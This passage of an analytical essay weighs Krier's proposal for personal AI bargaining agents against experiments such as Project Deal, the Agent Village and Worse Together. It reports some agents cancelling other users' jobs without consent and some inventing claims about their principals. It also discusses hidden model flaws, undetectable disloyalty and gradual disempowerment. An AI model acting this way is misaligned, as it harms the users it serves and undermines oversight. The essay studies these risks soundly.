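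Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, in which the deals were not carried out. In the real version and one of the others, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an equal chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Together, these differences put the price about $5 higher when Opus sold to Haiku than when Haiku sold to Opus, or a quarter of the mean price of $20.05. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did.

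Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect, so at least in this market, people couldn't make up for a weak agent by giving it tougher instructions.

Participants whose agents got them worse deals mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 ranked Opus's results higher and 11 ranked Haiku's higher, a split that could easily be chance. The sample was small, and people might have looked harder at prices they had to pay. But the participants saw the results of all four markets before ranking them, while customers in an ordinary market would never see what a better agent would have got. Krier relies on users abandoning agents that serve them badly, which is hard to do if they can't tell how well they are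 being served.

Krier knew of the experiment when he spoke to Benzell and Fradkin. He replied that people with weaker agents would still be better off than with no bargaining agents, and that the returns to better models would probably diminish. *Project Deal* compared only two models, so it can't show whether returns diminish. Diminishing returns are plausible when agents negotiate over a used bike, because there is little to learn about it, but less so in a dispute over a factory's emissions, where a better agent could find more evidence and anticipate more of the other side's moves.

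His first reply is stronger. A tenant without a lawyer already faces a landlord who has one, and a mediocre free agent might narrow that gap. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) note in *Agentic Inequality* that societies tolerate large differences in access to legal and financial advice, and ask whether differences between agents should be judged by the same standard or a stricter one.

Sharp and colleagues also consider whether people have an agent at all and how many they can run. Even if improving an agent's quality brings diminishing returns, a company could still run thousands of agents against a household's one, for instance to try different offers on every street and learn who settles for least. They expect such advantages to compound. They also warn that banks, cloud providers and large platforms could become gatekeepers by controlling the systems that agents have to use. Even identical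 agents might serve people unequally, because some people are better at instructing them. One comment on the Cosmos Institute's site called Krier's world a dream for the technically literate and a nightmare for "someone under the API", meaning roughly someone directed by software.

Sharp and colleagues think falling costs could make "good enough" agents widely available. They also discuss "universal basic agency", a guaranteed minimum of AI assistance that resembles Krier's compute allocation. They leave open whether a government should run a public agent or subsidize private ones, and warn that backing a single provider could lock people in.

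### What a coalition of the poor can get

Krier's main answer to concentrated wealth is to let people bargain as a group. He complains that a polluter is more likely to build in a Brazilian favela than in the Hamptons, even if building in the favela does more harm to society. Under his remedy, 10,000 residents would instantly form a coalition and name a collective price for accepting a factory's emissions.

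Suppose the residents would accept $300 each, or $3 million in all, to allow emissions that are worth $20 million to the factory. If the residents hold the right to clean air and can agree among themselves, they could together demand nearly $20 million, or almost $2,000 each instead of nothing.

If the factory can go elsewhere, another poor town whose residents would accept $3 million will push the first town's price down towards that figure. A rich town of the same size might want $5,000 a person, or $50 million in total, so the factory would never go there. The pollution would still end up among the poor, though they would be paid something for it. If the law instead lets the factory emit, the coalition has to pay it not to, and 10,000 people who can spare $100 each have only $1 million to set against $20 million.

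### Promises that rulers can't make

Whatever price the coalition gets, the deal depends on the state honoring it. Krier himself raises this issue, which the economist Daron Acemoglu calls the "political Coase theorem" problem. If the Coase theorem applied to politics, citizens could pay a bad ruler to govern well. But rulers can't credibly promise not to exploit their power later, because no outside authority enforces contracts with them.

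A ruler might take $100 million a year from a monopoly that costs the citizens $300 million a year. Both sides know they would gain if the citizens paid the ruler $200 million a year to end it. But the deal never happens, because if the ruler gives up power first, the citizens can stop paying, and if the citizens pay first, the ruler can keep both the money and the monopoly. AI agents could draft the contract quickly, but it would still be unenforceable.

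Krier proposes two countermeasures, the first of which is publicity. Agents would put a public price on things that people now take quietly, which would raise the political cost of bribery and expropriation. In his example, a billionaire who wants to close a public beach for a party must make an open offer to everyone who would lose access. He could still bribe an official, but people could compare the result with the public offers. This should help against corruption that depends on secrecy, but it would do little against a government willing to take things openly, which might use a public list of valuable rights to choose what to take.

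His other countermeasure is to automate much of the checking of government, including audits of public spending and monitoring for regulatory capture, where an industry gains control of its regulator. He doesn't say who would control the auditing. If the government did, it could decide which records the system sees, what counts as suspicious and who hears about it. Publishing the records would be closer to the spirit of the essay. Newspapers, opposition parties and citizens could then each have their own agents check them, and no single official could stop the audits.

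Someone would still have to act on what the agents found. A reader on the Cosmos Institute's site worried that a person with a more powerful agent could trick the payment system and then bribe whoever came to enforce the rules. Automation might also remove a safeguard against corruption. Today, clerks, accountants and police officers have to carry out a corrupt order, and some of them refuse or talk to journalists. Krier expects the state to be gradually automated, which would leave a ruler with fewer people to persuade.

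### When nobody needs people's work

Ordinary people, like officials, have leverage because others need them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, which gives people some means of defending their rights. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's participation. AI could remove that dependence step by step, without any machine seizing power. The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* similarly argues that labour-replacing AI would weaken society's incentives to care about people, while making those who already hold power more effective and harder to dislodge.

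Some economic theory points the same way. Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. That share can shrink even if wages don't fall, because the rest of the economy can grow faster than wages. A government in that economy would get very little of its revenue from taxing work.

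Many economists reply that comparative advantage will keep people useful, because even a superior AI should concentrate on what it does best and leave the rest to people. Kulveit's *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026) answers that this depends on the AI having more valuable work to do. If the owner can cheaply start another copy, people have to compete with the cost of that copy, which could be thousands of times lower than the minimum wage.

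Kulveit also disputes the assumption that property rights will continue. A property right is often a row in a database that a state or a company maintains, and it holds because the state has the force and the will to protect it. If the 10,000 residents staff the factory and buy its products, they can strike or boycott it, even when the courts are slow. If the factory runs without them and sells to other automated firms, they have only their recorded property rights to rely on. Their agents could still announce a price, but the factory would have little reason to pay it unless the state forced it to.

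People might also lose control of their own preferences, on which their agents would base every negotiation. Kulveit compares people in this position to a five-year-old whose parents can change what the child wants, often just by explaining things. Societies protect children by law and don't expect them to bargain for themselves. If adults came to need similar protection from more capable systems, he argues, one could no longer start from the classical liberal assumptions that Krier starts from.

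Several of Krier's readers put the objection more briefly. One asked on the Cosmos Institute's site why people would still matter if agents did large-scale bargaining at superhuman speed. Another said that chimpanzees' main problem is that humans don't share their goals, not high transaction costs or bad regulation.

Krier's essay partly answers the objection. Each agent he describes acts for one person, so people would still decide what the economy produces, even if they no longer did the work. The agents aren't a separate population with its own ends, as humans are to chimpanzees. He also keeps a state that enforces property and constitutional rights, and he wants automated safeguards against abuse of executive power. The chimpanzee comparison fails if all of that holds. But he assumes that the state will go on protecting people it doesn't need, and the objection is that it might not.

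Krier's most useful suggestion may be the basic compute allocation, which he proposed so that poor people could take part in bargaining. If income comes to depend on computing power instead of work, as in Restrepo's model, a share of that power would be worth much more than help with bargaining, because it could give everyone an income and some economic influence. But the allocation would be a promise by the state, which a later government could break. People would have a better chance of getting it written into a constitution, and of building courts and parties to defend it, while employers still depend on their work and the state on their taxes.

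## Agents' loyalty, group outcomes and the role of the state

A household with a guaranteed share of computing power still needs an agent that spends it in the household's interest. The company that built the agent and the government that regulates the company have their own interests. Krier therefore proposes that an agent obey three layers of authority, nested like Matryoshka dolls, instead of a single party.

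Krier's agents operate within three layers of control, and the outermost is the law. Users may not have their agents commit fraud, disable a hospital's computers or obtain materials for a bioweapon. Krier thinks existing law already bans most such acts, though lawyers still have to work out how to prove criminal intent when an agent acted, and how to divide responsibility among the companies behind it. The company that provides the agent sets the next layer through its terms, and may refuse whatever it considers harmful to its brand. Within those limits, the individual decides. Krier wants users to have great freedom to tune their agents and complete control over the profile that an agent builds of them.

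This order is hard to reconcile with the idea of the agent as a fiduciary. If a provider's terms let its agent favour companies that pay a commission, the agent can obey the law and the terms and still cost its principal money. Legislators could prevent this by putting a duty of loyalty in the outermost layer, but Krier relies mainly on competition.

### Whether competition weeds out disloyal agents

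Krier expects users to identify and abandon "parasitic" agents quickly, because switching would cost almost nothing. He points out that the number of developers is growing and costs are falling. Network effects, which keep people on a social media site because their friends are there, are also much weaker for agents.

But Krier describes a good agent as valuable because it has learned so much about its user, and a replacement would have to learn it all from scratch. If a user values the time this would take at $300, her provider can take almost $300 from her through slightly worse deals before leaving becomes worthwhile, even if she notices every cent.

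Changing agents would be easier if users could take their profiles with them. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, a report on the June 2026 trial at Edge Esmeralda, describes a simple way to do this. Participants asked the chatbot they normally used to write out what it knew about them, removed anything they didn't want to share, and gave the rest to their new agent. A legal right to export this information would make Krier's assumption more plausible.

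Switching also depends on who supplies the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform supplies to its customers as a bowling alley supplies shoes. A user's own agent can compare several shops and carry the user's preferences between them, but it takes effort to set up, and platforms may slow it down or shut it out. A platform's agent works immediately and has access to data that outsiders lack. But it may steer customers towards what the platform wants to sell, is harder to inspect, and can't follow a customer to a rival.

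Krier told Benzell and Fradkin that he expected some platforms to insist on their own agents, and that it wasn't clear whether users would own the agents they used. If a large shop admits only its own agent, customers can change agents only by changing shops, so they gain little from competition among agent providers.

Users also have to notice bad service before they can leave, and in Anthropic's *Project Deal* the people with weaker agents mostly didn't notice. Competition can even favour the worse product. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), which Krier co-wrote, warns that rigorous safety checks may make an agent slower and more expensive to run. Buyers who can't tell a checked agent from an unchecked one will tend to choose the cheaper one, so careful providers lose customers. The paper proposes safety certificates that would let careful providers charge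 more, but acknowledges that the risks of a complex task are hard to estimate in advance.

### Failures that nobody sees

Krier calls the individual layer the hardest part in practice, because it is unclear how to design an agent that is loyal to its user or how to show that an agent is loyal. But he doesn't think alignment, the task of making AI systems do what people intend, is something to be "solved". He compares demanding a solution to asking, after the invention of writing, how to guarantee that whatever people write is true. Nobody can guarantee that, and he thinks the truth societies do get comes from their institutions.

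In the podcast, he said that alignment had gone better than he would have guessed a decade ago. He also assumed that some people would train or instruct agents to do harm. Societies would have to respond as they do to harmful people, with rules, laws and norms that discourage or punish bad behaviour. He considered work on the models' own values important but insufficient.

This is a sensible reply to anyone who wants a guarantee, but institutions can correct a false newspaper story because anyone can read and check it. When two agents negotiate in private, their principals normally see only the result. If a woman's agent wrongly tells the neighbours' agents that she doesn't mind noise, she learns only that there is a party. Krier argues that markets have good incentives to fix such faults because nobody wants an agent that games its instructions. That holds for faults that customers can see,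 but a provider loses no business over faults they can't see, so somebody would have to test agents on the users' behalf.

### The Agent Village

Even a loyal agent can make things worse for other people and their agents. The Agent Village, a trial at Edge Esmeralda, gave some early evidence of this. Its organisers, Edge City and Cosmos Institute, gave each participant a separate agent with its own memory rather than running one central AI for everyone. They counted 239 agents and 4,866 recorded messages from participants. The early messages were mostly practical questions about dinner and the calendar.

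The agents also negotiated introductions. A person might want a co-founder, a hiking partner or a buyer for a spare bottle of milk, and the agents questioned each other about whether a meeting would suit both sides. Software from Index Network, a company that builds matching tools, identified 9,688 possible connections. The agents held 11,593 negotiation sessions, 82% of which ended within two exchanges. People saw 572 of the possible connections and accepted 147 of them by starting a chat.

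For accepted connections, the median negotiation took 4.9 seconds, but the median time from discovery until both people had said yes was 20 hours. This supports Krier's claim that agents can make bargaining take very little time and effort, and suggests that people's attention then becomes the bottleneck. Ivan Vendrov, one of the leaders of the experiment, said that schedules overflowed in the opening week. A single talk brought him four or five requests to meet, and scheduling them all was also a chore.

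The agents sometimes made mistakes about their own principals. One tester praised the setup and then found that the agent had "hallucinated an interesting summary about me". Other agents attributed invented ideas to their principals. In a negotiation over a street or a building, such an error could become part of a deal before the principal saw it.

Residents also created 82 AI representatives called Sims, each with written values and a speaking style, to distribute a community fund. In each of ten rounds, every participating Sim estimated how much good more money would do for each proposal, and software combined the estimates to allocate $1,000. The $10,000 went to projects including a sauna, filament for 3D printers, a trauma-imaging study and a bucket hat made from recycled fishing nets. The residents did not confirm the allocation before it was recorded. One said their Sim had voted much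 as they would have, while another corrected a vote. Cosmos Institute concluded that when more is at stake, people must be able to inspect, correct and withdraw decisions made in their name.

Agents working for their own users also used up credits that the whole village shared. Each agent's use left less for the others. Krier wants agents to price externalities of this kind, but the organisers describe no market in the credits. They concluded that aligning each agent with its user does not automatically produce a good result for the group.

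The trial can't show whether the village was better off with agents. The organisers wrote the report, the participants had chosen to live in a village full of people who like building software, and there was no comparison group without agents. Nobody paid a neighbour for noise or settled any other externality at a negotiated price. Before the village opened, Edge Esmeralda (2026) promised preregistered hypotheses, surveys at the beginning and end, and a public dataset. It predicted that active agents would help people make more acquaintances, and said the harder question was whether these would lead to more than a polite exchange. The organisers' report contains counts and anecdotes but no survey results, and the count of 147 new chats doesn't show whether they led to anything more.

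### One agent each or one for everyone

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) made the comparison that the village lacked, though in simulations. They used up to five models and 77 scenarios in which several users' requests competed for something shared. In one arrangement, a single agent, the coordinator, served all the users. In the others, each user had a separate agent, which either could or could not message the other agents. They normally ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement.

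In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A Claude Opus 5 coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when they could exchange messages and 7% when they couldn't. Many agents in large teams did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

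Agents built on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so the group apparently did better when some agents took what they needed. This is a difficulty for the view that voluntary agreement will produce the best result.

The gap was smaller where four programmers wanted their fixes merged into shared software before a deadline. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 81% of the best feasible value, compared with 92% for the coordinator. In a clinic where urgent patients needed places in a full calendar and the facts about each patient arrived over several calls, separate agents achieved 70.2% and the coordinator 84.6%. Messaging made Opus 5 agents less successful in the clinic. Across both versions of that setting, agents that shared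 patient notes but couldn't message each other succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for those that could.

In the fourth setting, agents arranged a group food order or booking in which one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams that could exchange messages. In nearly all team runs, somebody sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent received it before committing in only 47–67% of runs. In more than half of the Claude teams' runs, an agent also made a claim about a person that it had no information to support.

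Simple rules prevented many of the failures. When Paliskara and colleagues told clinic agents not to fob urgent patients off with alternatives, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call, the Opus 5 teams' success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator, which hadn't received these instructions, had a success rate of 84.3%. The researchers also reran failed food orders and bookings. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73.1% of the Opus 5 failures, compared with 45.5% for a plain rerun. Separate agents can therefore do well if somebody gives them suitable common rules, but there may be nobody who can do this when the agents come from different companies.

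Krier has a good defence against these results, because the agents had no starting rights to sell and no way to pay each other. Suppose that four researchers each owned a quarter of the budget. One with a job worth $20 could sell her share for $50 to a colleague who needed it for a job worth $90, and both would gain. The coordinator also had an easier task than a real planner would, since the users had no reason to exaggerate. If researchers knew that urgent jobs went first, many would overstate how urgent theirs were. The coordinator also handled only sixteen researchers, so its success doesn't show that an agent could run a city.

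A different problem arises when agents react alike. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, an experiment from September 2026, people and AI agents received the same traffic warning. The agents reacted to it in the same way, which slowed them down as a group. In mixed groups with 15 agents, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44. Krier expects many agents to derive from a few common models, so the trucks that avoid one street's clean air fee might all choose the same detour. Charging more for the detour as its traffic increased could spread them out, if the price changed fast enough.

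### What remains for the state

Krier would have the state define property rights, enforce contracts, punish crime, guarantee constitutional rights and protect people from violence. He says that his system can price diesel fumes or a blocked view, but not the "non-negotiable". Someone who wants to release a pathogen, for example, isn't trying to reach a deal. If a discovery made it easy for one person to build a nuclear weapon or start a pandemic, Krier would want the state to forbid such acts.

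Prices fail here even when nobody means any harm, as an invented example shows. A laboratory worth $1 billion plans an experiment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a pandemic that would kill ten million people. If each life is valued at $10 million, the expected harm is $10 billion, ten times what the laboratory could pay in advance. If it paid only after an accident, it would owe $100 trillion and go bankrupt after paying a hundred-thousandth of that. The threat of paying compensation would barely affect its decision, so somebody has to be able to stop the experiment beforehand.

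This exception fits Krier's case against planners fairly well. He objects that officials can't know details such as which nights a baby sleeps badly, but judging and controlling a pathogen takes expertise, inspections and the power to say no, not that kind of knowledge. The line is hard to draw, however. Chemical plants, dams and new AI models lie somewhere between a diesel truck and a pandemic, and an official who decides which of them the market may handle is making a regulator's judgment.

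The exception also affects the middle layer. Krier welcomes a market in which many companies can modify models and users can leave a provider that refuses too much. But a person who wants help with a bioweapon can also try one provider after another. If one careless provider is enough to cause a disaster, the state has to impose a minimum standard on all of them, possibly including those that only modify other companies' models. That gives advocates of central control a good part of what they want, though not a government monopoly on AI.

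Agents might therefore replace only part of top-down governance, mainly rules about harms that are local, reversible and small enough to compensate, such as those on noise, parking and delivery routes. There are many such rules, and better ones would be worth having, but they don't cover the harms that most worry people who want to centralise AI.

### Whether many agents are safer than one

Krier ends by arguing that a failure to align a single, centralised AGI would be catastrophic, whereas millions of pairs of users and agents form a parallel experiment from which society can learn. This advantage largely depends on whether the agents fail independently. Suppose each model has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that makes it act against its users in a crisis. If a million agents ran on a million independently developed models, about 10,000 would fail and the others could help contain the damage.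 If they all ran on one model, there would be a 99% chance that none failed and a 1% chance that all of them did. A market with a few common models is closer to the second case.

Many agents could also become dangerous together. *Distributional AGI Safety* argues that AGI may first emerge from a group of agents, none of them generally intelligent, that delegate tasks to whichever agent has the right skill or tool. People might not recognise it immediately, since no single system would pass a test for general intelligence. The paper suggests that a multi-agent system "may potentially prove to be a more governable substrate", because overseers can watch agents' dealings more easily than the internal reasoning of one system. This suggestion is more cautious than Krier's conclusion and depends on a good deal of regulation.

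Tomašev and colleagues would keep agent markets partly sealed off from the open internet and the financial system, tie every agent to a legal owner, and install circuit breakers that stop trading when risks rise. They also propose measures against monopoly and taxes on externalities, such as a fee for an agent that fills a shared database with redundant text. They consider a tiny tax on interactions between agents to discourage spam and brute-force haggling.

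The paper warns that if agents became almost frictionless to deploy, the agent economy could grow faster than the means of keeping it safe, so some friction would be deliberate. This is in tension with the essay's promise to obliterate transaction costs. The paper also accepts that its plan needs some central enforcement, which powerful people or the agents themselves might capture. Krier's two positions are compatible if the friction is small and well placed, but the state would then have to guarantee a much more extensive framework than the essay suggests.

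People might also voluntarily give AIs too much power, which none of these controls addresses. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that even if every AI were aligned with its user and developer, people would keep handing AIs more power until AIs controlled the future. A market of loyal agents could speed this up, because each person would have good reason to delegate a little more.

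### Neighbours and citizens

Delegation could also change how people relate to each other. Benzell illustrated this on the podcast with *Helldivers 2*, a video game set in a fascist state that calls itself a democracy. Under its "Managed Democracy", citizens fill in a questionnaire about their preferences and an algorithm calculates the best policy. Krier agreed that this extreme version looked very undesirable, and brought up the philosopher Michael Sandel, who argues that pricing some things damages them. A host who has paid $65 for permission to hold a party may feel no need to apologise, invite the neighbour or keep quiet the next time she is ill. One reader on the Cosmos Institute's site objected that much of the pricing Krier describes is already possible and that people hate it.

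Krier wants to keep neighbourliness and civic life out of the market, and thinks people should choose for themselves where to take part. He would happily have an agent follow his local council, because he wouldn't attend its meetings anyway. An agent might also serve a principal's higher aims by telling them to read up on an issue before deciding.

His test of what a person would have done otherwise works for someone who never goes to meetings. It works less well over time, because people who do go may stop once an agent can attend for them, and later generations may never start. The village's organisers had a similar concern, writing that a person could gain more representation while reading fewer proposals, hearing fewer opposing arguments and changing their mind less often. Taking part in politics shapes people's preferences as well as recording them, and an agent that has learned last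 year's preferences can't easily reproduce that shaping effect.

### Institutions between the individual and the state

Another reader on the same site thought the Matryoshka picture left out most of society. Between the individual and the state there are unions, housing co-operatives, school boards, professional bodies and clubs, which overlap instead of nesting and have no single authority at the top. *Economic Coordination within Emergent Institutional Ecologies*, a paper from the market-oriented Mercatus Center, similarly criticises economic theories that treat all of a society's political bodies as one "government" and assume that it creates order by planning.

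The criticism is a little unfair to Krier, who says there are many possible layers and describes three for simplicity. He also proposes bargaining clubs, and mentions guilds and agents that negotiate for whole neighbourhoods. But he mostly presents these bodies as ways to make deals, and they could do more.

A consumer association could find failures that individual users miss by sending the same request through a thousand agents. It might discover that one provider's customers pay $3 more per purchase, which a single customer would probably never notice. Publishing the result could make competition work as Krier hopes. A clinic or housing co-operative could set the common rules that helped the agents in *Worse Together*, and its members could change them without waiting for national legislation. One of the village's organisers wants to try something similar with "mezzanine agents", which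 would oversee groups of personal agents and look for patterns that those agents can't see.

A homeowners' association can obstruct building as stubbornly as a single holdout, and a professional body may protect its members from competition. But members can attend meetings, learn what the others want and vote out the people in charge, which is harder to do with an agent provider or a national government.
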